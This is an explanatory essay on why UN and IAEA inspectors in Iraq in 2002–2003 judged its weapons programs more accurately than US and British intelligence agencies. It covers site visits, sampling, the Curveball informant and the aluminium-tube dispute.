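# Why on-site inspectors can outperform national intelligence agencies on weapons programs

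## Inspectors, intelligence agencies and what each said about Iraq

A state that signs an arms control agreement needs a way to check whether the other parties keep it. It can rely on its national intelligence agency, which collects and assesses secret information, works mostly from outside the other country and answers to its own government. Or the parties can agree to on-site inspection, in which authorised experts visit places in the inspected state to look, measure, take samples, copy records and question staff.

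Before the invasion of March 2003, intelligence agencies and international inspectors both tried to establish whether Saddam Hussein's government still had nuclear, biological or chemical weapons (together, weapons of mass destruction or WMD), or programs to make them. American and British agencies judged that it did, and their governments made this the main case for war. The inspectors, who had been back in Iraq for just under four months, reported no evidence of such weapons or programs. The findings of the search after the invasion were much closer to the inspectors' conclusions than to the agencies'. The reasons matter to anyone designing a new agreement, including one on AI, because somebody has to judge whether the parties are complying.

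### Two ways of finding out

Intelligence agencies assess a weapons program by piecing together indirect evidence. Satellites photograph buildings and vehicles, and listening stations intercept communications. States call this remote collection "national technical means" when they use it to check an agreement. Human sources, such as agents and defectors, report what they have seen or claim to have seen. Purchase records also help, since a state that wants to enrich uranium or make nerve agent usually has to buy machines, metals and chemicals abroad. Little of this evidence is conclusive on its own. Much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and prohibited uses, and a satellite photograph of a rebuilt factory shows little of what is inside.

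Iraq was a hard target for intelligence agencies, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by the commission that the US president set up to explain the intelligence failure. The chapter notes that the United States had no embassy there and often ran its human sources from a distance, and that few Iraqi officials knew much about the weapons programs. The commission still thought the agencies should have done better, because Iraq had been a priority for years and they had collected "precious little" on its weapons.

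Inspectors begin with a declaration, the inspected state's written account of its sites, equipment, materials and imports. They test it by visiting sites (usually without warning), taking samples of air, soil and water, copying documents and interviewing the people who did the work. This gives them several independent ways to detect a false account. Their weakness is that they need the state to let them in, and they need to know where to go.

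Inspectors and intelligence agencies also gave each other information. Blix (2003) acknowledged in *Weapons Inspectors' Briefing on Iraq, UN Security Council, March 7* that American and French reconnaissance aircraft took pictures for the inspectors in 2003. Governments also gave inspectors tips naming a site, person or purchase to check, and the agencies drew on years of inspectors' reports. The two groups reached their judgements in different ways but used some of the same information.

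### Who inspected Iraq, and when

Three international bodies inspected Iraq's weapons programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, handled nuclear inspections throughout. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) covered chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles from 1991 to 1998. The Security Council created its successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999 and did not close it until 2008, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10* (2008). Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNMOVIC, and Mohamed ElBaradei ran the IAEA.

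The order of events matters for judging who knew what:

- **April 1991.** After a US-led coalition drives Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council's ceasefire terms require Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. The IAEA carries out the first inspection in May, and UNSCOM follows in June.
- **1991 to December 1998.** UNSCOM and the IAEA uncover and dismantle most of the old programs, against a good deal of Iraqi obstruction. Inspectors leave in December 1998.
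- **December 1998 to November 2002.** Four years pass without inspectors in the country under this mandate.
- **October 2002.** The US agencies issue their joint estimate.
- **8 November 2002.** The Security Council adopts resolution 1441, which demands immediate access.
- **27 November 2002.** UNMOVIC and the IAEA resume inspections.
- **7 December 2002.** Iraq hands over a declaration of more than 12,000 pages, in which UNMOVIC (2003) found little significant new information about the banned weapons programs.
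- **7 March 2003.** Blix and ElBaradei give the Security Council their last major briefing before the war.
- **18 March 2003.** The UN withdraws its international staff, a day after the last inspections and a day before the fighting starts.

The Iraq Survey Group later checked everyone's claims. The US Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence commissioned it, and Charles Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* dates its work from May 2003 to September 2004. Cirincione, Mathews and Perkovich (2004), in *WMD in Iraq*, put its size at 1,300 to 1,400 people, of whom 200 to 300 were actively searching, compared with about 100 inspectors for UNMOVIC and 17 for the IAEA. Its first head, David Kay, had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 and had publicly argued for the invasion. Duelfer, once UNSCOM's deputy chairman, took over in early 2004 and published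 the main findings that autumn, beginning with *Regime Strategic Intent*.

The group's sponsors had strong reason to want weapons found, so its negative findings are hard to dismiss. They are not perfect, because detainees feared prosecution and withheld information, looters or the regime had stripped some sites before the searchers arrived, and Iraq had too many conventional munitions for anyone to examine them all. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Duelfer told senators there was still a slim chance of leftover stocks. Kerr's *Final Iraq Report Downplays Brain Drain* says that the last addenda, which the CIA released in April 2005, did not change the main conclusions.

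### The claims beside the findings

The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, is the fairest text to judge them by. They wrote it in about three weeks, and Congress received it ten days before voting to authorise force. It was more careful than the speeches that followed. Cirincione and his co-authors counted forty caveats in the declassified excerpts, and officials dropped most of them in public. Other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

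The table compares the agencies' key judgments in *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) with the inspectors' position when they left Iraq and the Iraq Survey Group's conclusions.

| Weapon type | October 2002 estimate | Inspectors, by March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its program and will probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissents. | IAEA: no evidence or plausible indication of a revived program; review unfinished. | Iraq ended its program in 1991. No evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. |
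| Biological | All key parts of an offensive program are active, and most are larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. Iraq has mobile production plants. | UNMOVIC: no evidence of a resumed program; no mobile plants found; old anthrax stocks still unaccounted for. | Iraq apparently destroyed its weapons in 1991–92 and abandoned the program around 1995–96. No evidence of mobile plants. |
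| Chemical | Iraq has resumed making mustard and nerve agents and probably holds at least 100 tonnes of agent, possibly 500. | UNMOVIC: no evidence of a resumed program; some empty warheads and other remnants; old stocks of the nerve agent VX still unaccounted for. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. No credible sign of later production; a few old munitions. |
| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the 150 km limit, and perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds. It is developing a drone, probably to deliver biological agent. | UNMOVIC: the Al Samoud 2 missile breaks the limit, and Iraq has begun destroying it; drones still under review. | Iraq was developing missiles beyond the limit and had designs for ranges of 400 to 1,000 km. No evidence that it kept Scuds after 1991. |

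The clearest error in the table concerns chemical weapons. The agencies thought Iraq had a stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes, much of it added within the previous year, but admitted in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" on it. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq could have produced mustard agent in quantity within three to six months, but Iraq had not done so.

The commission said missile range was "just about the only thing" the agencies got right, and the inspectors got it right too. In February 2003, an international panel of experts calculated that the Al Samoud 2 could exceed its permitted range. Iraq disputed this but gave in, and by 7 March it had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UNMOVIC supervision. The Scuds that Iraq was suspected of hiding seem not to have existed.

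The commission's verdict is perhaps a little harsh in one respect. The agencies also wrote that Saddam remained intent on getting nuclear weapons, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he did want to rebuild his capability once UN sanctions ended. Inspectors said much less about his intentions. They reported on what Iraq had and was doing, and the agencies did badly on those questions.

### In what sense the inspectors were right

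The inspectors never said that Iraq had no weapons, and the nuclear and non-nuclear teams differed in how close they came to saying so.

On 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* that three months of IAEA inspections had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons program. Inspectors had seen no sign of nuclear work in the buildings that satellites had shown as new or rebuilt since 1998, and he rejected the best-known claims about aluminium tubes and uranium from Niger. The IAEA's final account, the *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), repeated this conclusion but added that the review was incomplete. With continued Iraqi cooperation, the agency expected to need another two to three months before it could give the Council "credible assurance", and even that would have carried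 some uncertainty.

UNMOVIC was more guarded. That June, Blix (2003) reported in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that it had never found evidence of continued or resumed programs, or significant quantities of banned items apart from the Al Samoud 2 system. But the list of weapons and materials that Iraq had once possessed and could not account for was as long when the inspectors left as when they arrived. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), the working document that set out this list, runs to 173 pages. Blix held that Iraq had to produce the missing items or proof of their destruction, and that without this nobody could be confident the old programs were over.

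That list was hard to shorten, and some of its questions may no longer have been answerable. For example, Iraq said that in 1991 it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs, which were built to carry biological agents, but it had not kept adequate proof. UNMOVIC watched Iraqi crews dig up the site. Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) reports that these excavations and UNSCOM's earlier ones accounted for 128 bombs. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group had unrestricted access to the country and raised the figure to at least 132. It never accounted for the other 25, and it was not sure that 157 was the correct total.

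The agencies and the inspectors saw many of the same gaps in Iraq's accounts but drew different conclusions. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies took gaps in what Iraq had told UNSCOM as a sign that Saddam was hiding Scuds. Blix told the Council that nobody should conclude that "something exists just because it is unaccounted for", but that it might still exist. This is probably the most important difference between the two sides, and it has little to do with who knew more about any particular missile.

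### Who "we" were

In January 2004, just after leaving the Iraq Survey Group, Kay told the US Senate that "we were almost all wrong". Mathews (2004), in *Inspectors Had the Real WMD Clues*, objected within weeks that UN inspectors had been "getting it largely right" while the two governments were getting the picture wrong. Robert Kelley, who had been the IAEA team's deputy for analysis in Iraq, also disagreed with Kay. "We were not wrong," he wrote in *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, an essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. He said the team knew by early 2003, "at a very high level of confidence", that Iraq had no nuclear weapons effort of any kind.

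Kelley was assessing his own team's work, and he recalls more confidence than the IAEA expressed to the Security Council at the time, but the record supports him on the nuclear question. His claim that both inspectorates had it "almost perfectly right" is too generous to UNMOVIC, which had found no weapons but had not reached a conclusion. Mathews's "largely right" is more accurate. UNSCOM and UNMOVIC also missed undeclared laboratories run by Iraq's intelligence service, though the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that the laboratories made agents for military use.

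From here on, inspectors "outperform" an intelligence agency if their statements are closer than the agency's to what a later, fuller search finds, and if the confidence they express fits their evidence. They do not have to prove that a state has disarmed or find everything it hid.

A sceptic could reply that no later discovery can disprove a statement like "no evidence so far, but we can't rule it out". This objection has some force against UNMOVIC, since a large hidden stockpile would have embarrassed Blix without strictly contradicting him. It has much less force against the IAEA, which made definite statements about particular buildings and purchases. The Iraq Survey Group could have overturned those statements but did not.

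The agencies' and inspectors' judgments are also hard to compare because they were made at different times. The agencies wrote in October 2002, and the inspectors gave their verdicts the following March, after months on the ground. In October, the IAEA did not know whether Iraq had restarted its program either. It had spent the four-year gap in inspections studying satellite pictures and other material from abroad, which it later called "no substitute for on-site inspections", and it could not answer the question until its people could inspect sites in Iraq. They had done so by March, but on the day of the last inspections President Bush was still telling Americans that intelligence left "no doubt" that Iraq was hiding weapons.

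## What physical access to a site can settle

The inspectors worked fast once back in Iraq. According to the IAEA's final account, its teams averaged 14 people and carried out 237 inspections at 148 locations, 27 of them new to the agency, covering more than 1,600 buildings. UNMOVIC had more staff and more kinds of weapons to look for. According to Arms Control Today, it made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new. That works out to six or seven inspections a day.

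For both bodies, inspectors already knew around four in five of these sites, so most of their work was finding out what had changed since 1998 rather than searching for unknown sites.

### The right to go anywhere

Resolution 1441 gave inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any building, record or vehicle they wanted to see. This included underground areas and the presidential compounds, which UNSCOM could previously enter only under special arrangements. Inspectors could freeze a site, stopping all movement in and around it while they worked. They could also bring in their own equipment, fly their own aircraft, and remove or destroy banned items.

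According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), Iraq had to declare all its weapons programs, name everyone who had worked on them, and let inspectors interview officials without a government observer, inside Iraq or abroad.

Inspectors already had much of this authority under the monitoring plan that the Security Council approved in 1991. It allowed unannounced inspections at any site, but Iraq had often blocked them. The bigger change in 2002 was that Iraq mostly complied, though interviews went less smoothly than site visits. The IAEA got into every facility it asked for "without conditions or delay", including private homes, and UNMOVIC reported prompt access in virtually all cases.

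### A visit from start to finish

Inspectors chose which sites to visit using their own files, Iraq's declarations, new satellite images and tips. By the end of February 2003, about a dozen countries had given UNMOVIC information that might be relevant to its work. One UNMOVIC staff member also searched published material for signs of Iraqi industry and purchases that could serve a weapons program.

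The team then had to arrive without warning, which was difficult because Iraqi officials, known as minders, went along on every trip. Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, from June 2003, explains that the minders knew when a team would set out and what sort of specialists were in it, but not where it was going, so they followed. Once the convoy was on the road, they could guess its direction and alert sites ahead. Inspectors gave advance notice only in a few cases, when they needed particular equipment at the site. UNMOVIC saw no convincing evidence for some commentators' claims at the time that Iraq routinely knew the destination in advance.

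Blix thought the value to Iraq of a few hours' warning depended on what it was hiding. Nobody could dismantle a missile program or move a large stock of chemical weapons in that time, but they could "squirrel away documents, vials". Surprise therefore mattered most when inspectors were looking for small items, and a visit still provided good evidence about large ones even if Iraq had a few hours' warning.

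At the site, the UNMOVIC team could stop people and vehicles from leaving. It then worked out the function and contents of each building, old or new, and compared them with what Iraq had declared. It checked equipment that earlier inspectors had tagged. At some sites, it used ground-penetrating radar to look for buried equipment or underground rooms. UNMOVIC also had ultrasonic detectors to check what was inside a closed warhead, and analysers to identify metal alloys.

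Inspectors next copied records, which grew into a separate investigation for the IAEA. It sent technical experts, customs investigators and computer forensic specialists to trading companies and the purchasing departments of state factories. They copied about 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data, including tenders, contracts, delivery papers and correspondence with suppliers. Such records are hard to fake convincingly at short notice because a foreign supplier usually has the other side of the correspondence. The inspectors were still working through the material when the war began.

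Inspectors also talked to the people they found on site. A log that the United Nations (2003) circulated describes a typical visit, to a private company near Mosul that made irrigation equipment. The team asked the manager what the company made, who used it, what raw materials went in and who had supplied the machinery. Then it inspected the factory and the offices. The visit took an hour. Such questions are useful because inspectors can check the answers against the machines and stock minutes later, which an intelligence officer questioning a defector in another country cannot do.

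### What air, water and dust reveal

Industrial work leaves traces that are hard to clean up completely. Particles escape into the air, settle on surfaces and wash into drains, and laboratories can identify them in very small amounts. Inspectors used these traces in several ways, depending on the kind of evidence.

Air samplers draw air through a filter that traps fine particles. The IAEA kept one in a fixed place in Iraq, moved two others around, and sent the filters to laboratories every week. The samplers ran only briefly, because the agency had to take the old ones out of Iraq for repair in December and did not get them back until January.

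Radiation surveys gave quicker results. Inspectors drove detectors past and through military camps, factories, truck parks and residential areas, looking for gamma rays, which can pass through walls. In 75 days they made 125 surveys, 42 of them at places the IAEA had never visited, and covered about 8,000 km. A detector in a vehicle can miss a source that is well shielded or too far away, so these surveys were better at finding carelessly stored material than material someone had taken care to hide.

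Water samples cover the widest area because a river carries traces from everything that drains into it. Samples from a limited number of points can provide evidence about a whole industrial region, including places that inspectors do not know about. Between 9 and 19 December 2002, the IAEA carried out its thirteenth survey of Iraq's main waterways and collected 91 samples, including water, sediment, sludge and living material.

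The December survey was sensitive enough to pick up radioisotopes that Iraq was using legally in medicine. Hospitals use these in small quantities, and traces presumably reached the rivers through the sewage system. A reactor or a plant separating plutonium would release far more, so the survey could probably have detected one. A clean result is weaker evidence that Iraq had no small centrifuge plant for enriching uranium, because such plants release very little.

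Swipe samples have a narrower use. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of a particular material. The IAEA used swipes and soil samples to check what had happened to Iraq's stock of HMX, a high explosive that has civilian uses but can also set off a nuclear weapon. In December 1998 inspectors had left 228 tonnes under seal. Iraq said it had since moved 32 tonnes elsewhere for civilian use. Inspectors found and resealed the other 196 tonnes or so, followed the paperwork for the missing 32, and visited the sites where it had supposedly gone. The samples confirmed that HMX had been at the sites Iraq named, but the agency had no technical way to check how much Iraq had actually exploded.

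Biological samples have much the same limit. UNMOVIC found anthrax DNA in liquid from two of the R-400 bombs that Iraqi crews dug up, and UNMOVIC (2003) later reported that a laboratory had identified the genotype, which can help match the material to a strain. This supported Iraq's account of what the bombs had carried. But the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) explains that the digging could not verify how much agent Iraq had made or destroyed. Iraq then suggested estimating the quantity by testing the soil where it said it had poured anthrax away. UNMOVIC's scientists were sceptical but agreed to try, and the testing did not settle the quantity.

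Sampling is much better at showing that a substance was present than at showing how much there once was. Many items on UNMOVIC's list of open questions were about amounts, which helps explain why the list hardly got shorter even with good access and good laboratories.

### Images against buildings

Access made the clearest difference where the agencies had seen a building only from above and had to guess what was in it. In October 2002, President Bush showed Americans a satellite image of Al Furat, where Iraq had once made centrifuges for its nuclear program, and implied that Iraq was rebuilding the program there. Satellite images could not show what the site was now used for, but Kelley wrote in his SIPRI essay that inspectors had known for years that it had become a repair facility for anti-aircraft missiles.

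Kelley says that UNMOVIC had free access to Al Furat when Bush spoke in October, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until late November. What they knew when he spoke must have come mainly from earlier inspections. So the image misled people partly because whoever prepared the speech had not used what inspectors already knew. A new visit was needed only to confirm that nothing had changed.

Inspectors had no earlier knowledge of the buildings that had gone up since 1998. These were the hardest cases for an analyst looking at images, because new construction at an old weapons site looks suspicious whatever its purpose. The IAEA found no nuclear work in them. It also told the Security Council that industrial capacity at most sites had "deteriorated substantially", because skilled people had left, foreign support had stopped and Iraq had not maintained its more sophisticated machines. Only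 a few of the sites had improved. The overall decline would have been hard to see from space, since a new roof could easily cover a factory that was less capable than it had been in 1990.

Some old weapons sites had changed their purpose. An IAEA (2003) press statement from 2 January records a visit by UNMOVIC chemists to Ash Sharqat, a former uranium enrichment site in northern Iraq that had become a chemical plant making nitric acid and ammonium nitrate. Both chemicals have ordinary uses, including in fertiliser, but can also go into explosives, so the plant still needed monitoring.

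Photographs of vehicles caused similar trouble. Part of the case that US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented to the Security Council on 5 February 2003 rested on photographs of trucks and buildings. A decontamination truck beside a bunker would suggest chemical weapons, since crews want one nearby in case of a leak. Two inspectors later told German television that they had checked these claims on site, according to an AFP report in Dawn. One, a German whose job had been to check information from American intelligence, said his team had found the trucks and "none of them were decontamination trucks". His Norwegian colleague said that the ventilation systems photographed on roofs had nothing to do with banned weapons either. This testimony comes from an interview, and the German did not give his name, so it carries less weight than the IAEA's written findings, but it fits what the Iraq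 Survey Group found later.

### Informants against buildings

A visit can also test a human source's claims if the source has described a real place in enough detail. Adnan al-Haideri, an Iraqi defector whose story reached the *New York Times* in 2001, said he had coated buildings that he believed were for weapons programs with hard epoxy paint that would be easy to decontaminate. According to Kelley, inspectors had already visited some of these places in the early 1990s, and they went back in 2002 and found them harmless. Al-Haideri may well have painted the buildings, but he and the people who believed him were wrong to take the paint as a sign of weapons work.

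The most important informant was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. He told German intelligence that Iraq had put biological weapons plants on trucks so that inspectors would not find them. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he claimed there were seven production units at six locations, three of which had already started making agent. The US commission's *Case Study* found that nearly all American intelligence on these mobile plants came from him, and that he had made it up.

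The only site where Curveball claimed to have been was Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses about ten miles south-east of Baghdad. He said he had helped assemble a truck-mounted plant there in 1997. He said the trucks drove into the building at one end and out at the other, and he helped the Germans build a scale model of the building. He also passed on a story about an accident there in 1998 that had killed 12 technicians.

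On 8 February 2003, three days after Powell used Curveball's claims in his speech, UN inspectors visited the site Curveball had described. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* describes the visit. The doors were locked, so Rocco Casagrande, a microbiologist from Boston, climbed onto a UN vehicle and crawled in through a metal flap in the wall. He found a huge pile of corn inside. He scraped residue from cracks in the floor and holes in the wall, took another sample from an old shower basin outside, and tested all five samples that afternoon for the DNA of bacteria and viruses. The results were negative. Meanwhile, a British inspector noticed that the building had no garage doors where Curveball had said the trucks went in and out. A solid wall about six feet high surrounded most of the building.

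The visit contradicted Curveball's account, and the layout of the building was much stronger evidence against it than the samples were. Five scrapings taken more than four years after a supposed accident could easily have missed traces of it, and if the trucks had existed, they could have been driven away long before. The *Los Angeles Times* says the search proved that Curveball had lied. That slightly overstates the result, since the search disproved only what he had said about one building, though it was the only one he claimed to know at first hand.

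Satellite photographs from 1997 had already shown the wall, and British intelligence had pointed out that it conflicted with Curveball's story, so there was reason to doubt him without visiting Djerf al Nadaf. But someone who wanted to keep believing him could suppose that the wall was a temporary screen, or that the trucks used another entrance. Those explanations became much less plausible once an inspector had walked round the building.

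Inspectors also searched the other places Curveball had named. They questioned managers, took documents and used ground-penetrating radar, but found nothing to support his claims. An IAEA (2003) press statement from 10 February mentions a biological team's visit to a seed-processing facility near An Nu'maniyah, a town in one of the areas he had named, but does not give the reason for the visit. On 7 March, according to the transcript on Al-Bab, Blix told the Security Council that his teams had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no banned activity.

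Investigators could not fully disprove Curveball's story until the invading forces controlled the whole country. A team from the Iraq Survey Group then found his personnel file, which showed that his employer had fired him in 1995, just when he claimed to have started work on the trucks. The team also interviewed 60 of his relatives, friends and colleagues. The CIA finally declared his reports unreliable in May 2004.

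### How often the tips led to anything

Al-Haideri and Curveball are famous because they were so wrong, so their claims may not be typical of the leads that inspectors received. In the Arms Control Today interview, Blix said that UNMOVIC had gone to many sites based on intelligence from around the world. "In only three cases did we find anything," he said, and none of it related to weapons of mass destruction.

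The IAEA Bulletin (2004) lists the three finds as a collection of nuclear documents, some "Vulcan boosters" and several empty chemical warheads. (The boosters were perhaps the Volga missile engines that UNMOVIC discovered in larger numbers than Iraq had declared.) Blix's description was slightly oversimplified, since even an empty chemical warhead is related to chemical weapons. But none of the three finds was a usable weapon or a sign of a current program.

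The number of failed tips is harder to determine. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information* reports Blix's figure of around three dozen sites that British and American intelligence had said contained such weapons. If all three finds came from those sites, the success rate was about one in twelve, but Blix was also counting tips from other countries, so the true rate could be lower.

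The repeated failure of the agencies' leads was evidence against the October 2002 estimate as a whole, as well as against the individual tips. If Iraq had held the hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent that the agencies thought it might have, some of their best leads should have taken inspectors to part of it. Iraq might have removed documents and small samples before the inspectors came, but it is much less likely to have removed hundreds of tonnes of agent, because that would have taken time, left traces, and had to happen at site after site.

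### What a visit leaves open

A visit gives good evidence about one place at one time but much less about everywhere else, which was a serious problem for anything that Iraq could move. Blix said that when he had to leave, the two issues he most wanted to resolve were mobile facilities and underground stores. His staff had discussed road checks, with helicopters dropping inspectors at random points to sample passing trucks, but no police force they consulted could offer a good model, and they never tried it. UNSCOM had already had a frustrating search of this kind in 1994, when its inspectors acted on an Israeli tip and found only ice cream in Baghdad trucks marked "Tip Top Ice Cream".

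Even a real find can be hard to interpret. In January 2003, inspectors found a dozen empty chemical warheads at a military depot, and Blix asked the Security Council whether these were the tip of an iceberg or broken pieces of one that had gone. Inspectors could not tell from the warheads themselves. The nuclear documents were also ambiguous. They came from the home of a scientist who had worked on enriching uranium with lasers before 1991. They might have been part of a policy of hiding records in private houses, or he might just have taken his work home. Inspectors never found a second collection, so Blix left both possibilities open.

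No number of visits could prove that Iraq had no banned weapons. Blix compared this with trying to prove that there was no tennis ball in a room, and he admitted that in December 2002 he had believed Saddam still had such weapons. The inspections made him more sceptical, but Blix (2004), in *The Importance of Inspections*, said he reached a firm conclusion only at the end of May 2003. By then the occupying forces had questioned large numbers of scientists and soldiers and offered rewards for information, and nobody had led them to any weapons. He also warned that no inspection system can guarantee the absence of small research efforts or small facilities. The IAEA had the same difficulty with nuclear weapon design work, much of which needs little space. It found no sign of any since 1991, but said it would have needed more time to be sure.

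A visit is also poor evidence of intentions, as the IAEA's work on magnets in Iraq shows. Strong magnets are dual-use items that can go into centrifuge bearings. Inspectors traced the ones Iraq had bought to missile guidance systems, industrial machines, electricity meters and field telephones, and experts confirmed that none of the types Iraq had declared would work directly in a centrifuge. But Iraq had also signed a contract in 2001 for a magnet production line, and it probably had people who knew how to make the kind centrifuges need. It made economic sense to replace imports, but the line could also have served a future nuclear program. Inspectors could not tell what Iraq would do years later, so they proposed to keep monitoring the equipment.

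Access helps only if the people who have it can recognise what they are looking at. Soon after the invasion, American forces found two trailers full of equipment in northern Iraq. Although they could examine every pipe, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency published a paper within days that called the trailers mobile biological weapons plants and dismissed Iraq's explanation that they made hydrogen. When the Pentagon's agency then ordered a review, only one of 15 analysts stuck to the original finding, and the Iraq Survey Group later ruled out any biological weapons use. Hamish Killip, a British biological weapons expert who examined the trailers for the group, told the Los Angeles Times that they were poorly suited to making such weapons.

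## Technical expertise and the dispute over the aluminium tubes

American analysts could also examine the main evidence in the dispute over Iraq's nuclear program. In 2001 the intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. That June, authorities outside Iraq seized a shipment of about 2,000, and the agencies obtained samples. The CIA judged that Iraq wanted the tubes for rotors, the spinning cylinders inside the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Iraq told inspectors that the tubes were bodies for 81 mm artillery rockets.

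Most of the nuclear case against Iraq depended on who was right about the tubes. Albright (2003) recounts that before the war, President Bush and his officials described them as key centrifuge parts and said Iraq would soon be able to make uranium for weapons. In the October 2002 estimate, most agencies called the purchases "compelling evidence" that the nuclear program had restarted. But the US commission concluded in *Case Study* that the dispute was largely technical, and that analysts knew or could have found out the important facts.

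### What a centrifuge rotor has to do

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. Less than 1 per cent is the lighter uranium-235 that a bomb needs. A gas centrifuge separates the two by spinning uranium in gas form inside a tube. The heavier atoms move outwards slightly more, which leaves the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge separates very little, so a weapons program links thousands of them in a "cascade" and runs them continuously.

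A centrifuge's output rises steeply with the speed of the tube wall. At 90,000 revolutions a minute, the surface of an 81 mm tube moves at about 380 metres a second, faster than sound. The stress in a thin spinning tube is roughly the density of the material multiplied by the square of the wall speed, so a rotor material must be strong for its weight. Before 1991 Iraq had worked with carbon fibre and with maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy. The US Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear laboratories, estimated that 7075-T6 aluminium would perform about half as well.

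That formula does not include wall thickness. A thicker wall has more metal to carry the load, but the extra metal increases the load in the same proportion. The rotor can't spin any faster, and it becomes heavier, which strains the bearings and takes more energy. The aluminium rotors that the Energy Department knew of had walls about 1 mm thick, while Iraq's tubes had walls of 3.3 mm.

Diameter matters because a narrow tube has to turn faster to reach the same wall speed and leaves less room for the gas to circulate. The rotor in Iraq's best machine before the 1991 war was about 145 mm across, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Rotors also have to be extremely uniform, or vibration will break them apart. Iraq's contracts allowed deviations from the specified size two to five times larger than the Energy Department expected for a rotor.

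### What an 81 mm rocket needs

The requirements for a rocket body are easier to meet. It has to contain the pressure of the burning propellant for a short time, and a thicker wall helps. It should also be light, fit its launcher and survive storage without corroding. Pentagon engineers who work on American rockets told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that high-strength aluminium is the usual material for cheap rockets around the world, according to the committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004).

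Iraq already had such a rocket, the Nasser 81, which was a copy of the Italian Medusa air-to-ground rocket. Iraq had declared the rocket's tubes to inspectors in 1996. The table uses the committee's figures to compare those tubes with the ones Iraq tried to buy and with the centrifuge designs that came up in the dispute.

| Tube or rotor | Outer diameter | Wall | Length | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
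| Tubes Iraq tried to buy | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Iraq's rocket tubes, declared in 1996 | 81 mm | 3.3 mm | 900 mm | 7075-T6 aluminium |
| Zippe centrifuge, closest version | 76.2 mm | 1 mm | 332 mm | Another aluminium alloy |
| Beams centrifuge | 76.2 mm | 3.2 mm | about 900 mm | Duralumin, an aluminium alloy |
| Iraq's own early centrifuge | 96 mm | 6 mm | 651 mm | Duralumin |

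The tubes matched the rocket exactly, but they also resembled some centrifuge designs, so the CIA's argument had some basis. Their length and wall thickness were close to those of a design by the American physicist Jesse Beams, and their inner diameter was close to one used by the centrifuge pioneer Gernot Zippe. Iraq had built an early aluminium centrifuge largely by itself but had needed German engineers for its better ones. The CIA reasoned that Iraq might therefore choose a design it could build itself over the one that worked best.

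The Energy Department replied that nobody had got a Beams centrifuge past the pilot stage. Iraq had abandoned its own version, which leaked and vibrated. If Iraq started again, it would more likely use carbon fibre, since it had full drawings for that design and had got one machine to run. When Energy Department analysts asked which design the CIA expected Iraq to build with the tubes, a CIA analyst answered that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that he could not speculate.

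The CIA also overstated how closely the tubes matched Zippe's centrifuge rotors. Its comparison chart, which went into the October 2002 estimate, listed Zippe's rotors as having walls up to 2.8 mm thick and left out Iraq's rocket tubes. Energy Department analysts contacted Zippe, who confirmed that none of his designs had walls thicker than 1 mm.

### Quantity, price and spin tests

The number of tubes was also hard to reconcile with a nuclear program. According to *Case Study*, the prototype centrifuge Iraq built before the 1991 war had four to five times the separating capacity of one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000, which could have produced enough uranium for eight to ten bombs a year. The Energy Department pointed out that no country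 secretly pursuing nuclear weapons had ever operated so many centrifuges.

Each centrifuge would also have needed end caps, bearings and other parts, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence received no intelligence that Iraq was trying to buy these parts in similar numbers. The order was not unusual for rockets, since Iraq had 160,000 of the tubes in stock in 1989.

The October 2002 estimate treated the price Iraq had agreed to pay, up to $17.50 a tube, as another sign of a special project. Most reports put the price at only $15 or $16. An Energy Department analyst asked an American manufacturer for a quote on similar tubes, without the tight tolerances, and got $19.27.

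Iraq's secrecy was also weak evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges. UN resolutions banned it from importing tubes of this kind for any purpose, so it had to hide the purchase even if it only wanted them for rockets. It also used front companies to buy everyday goods that it could have imported legally.

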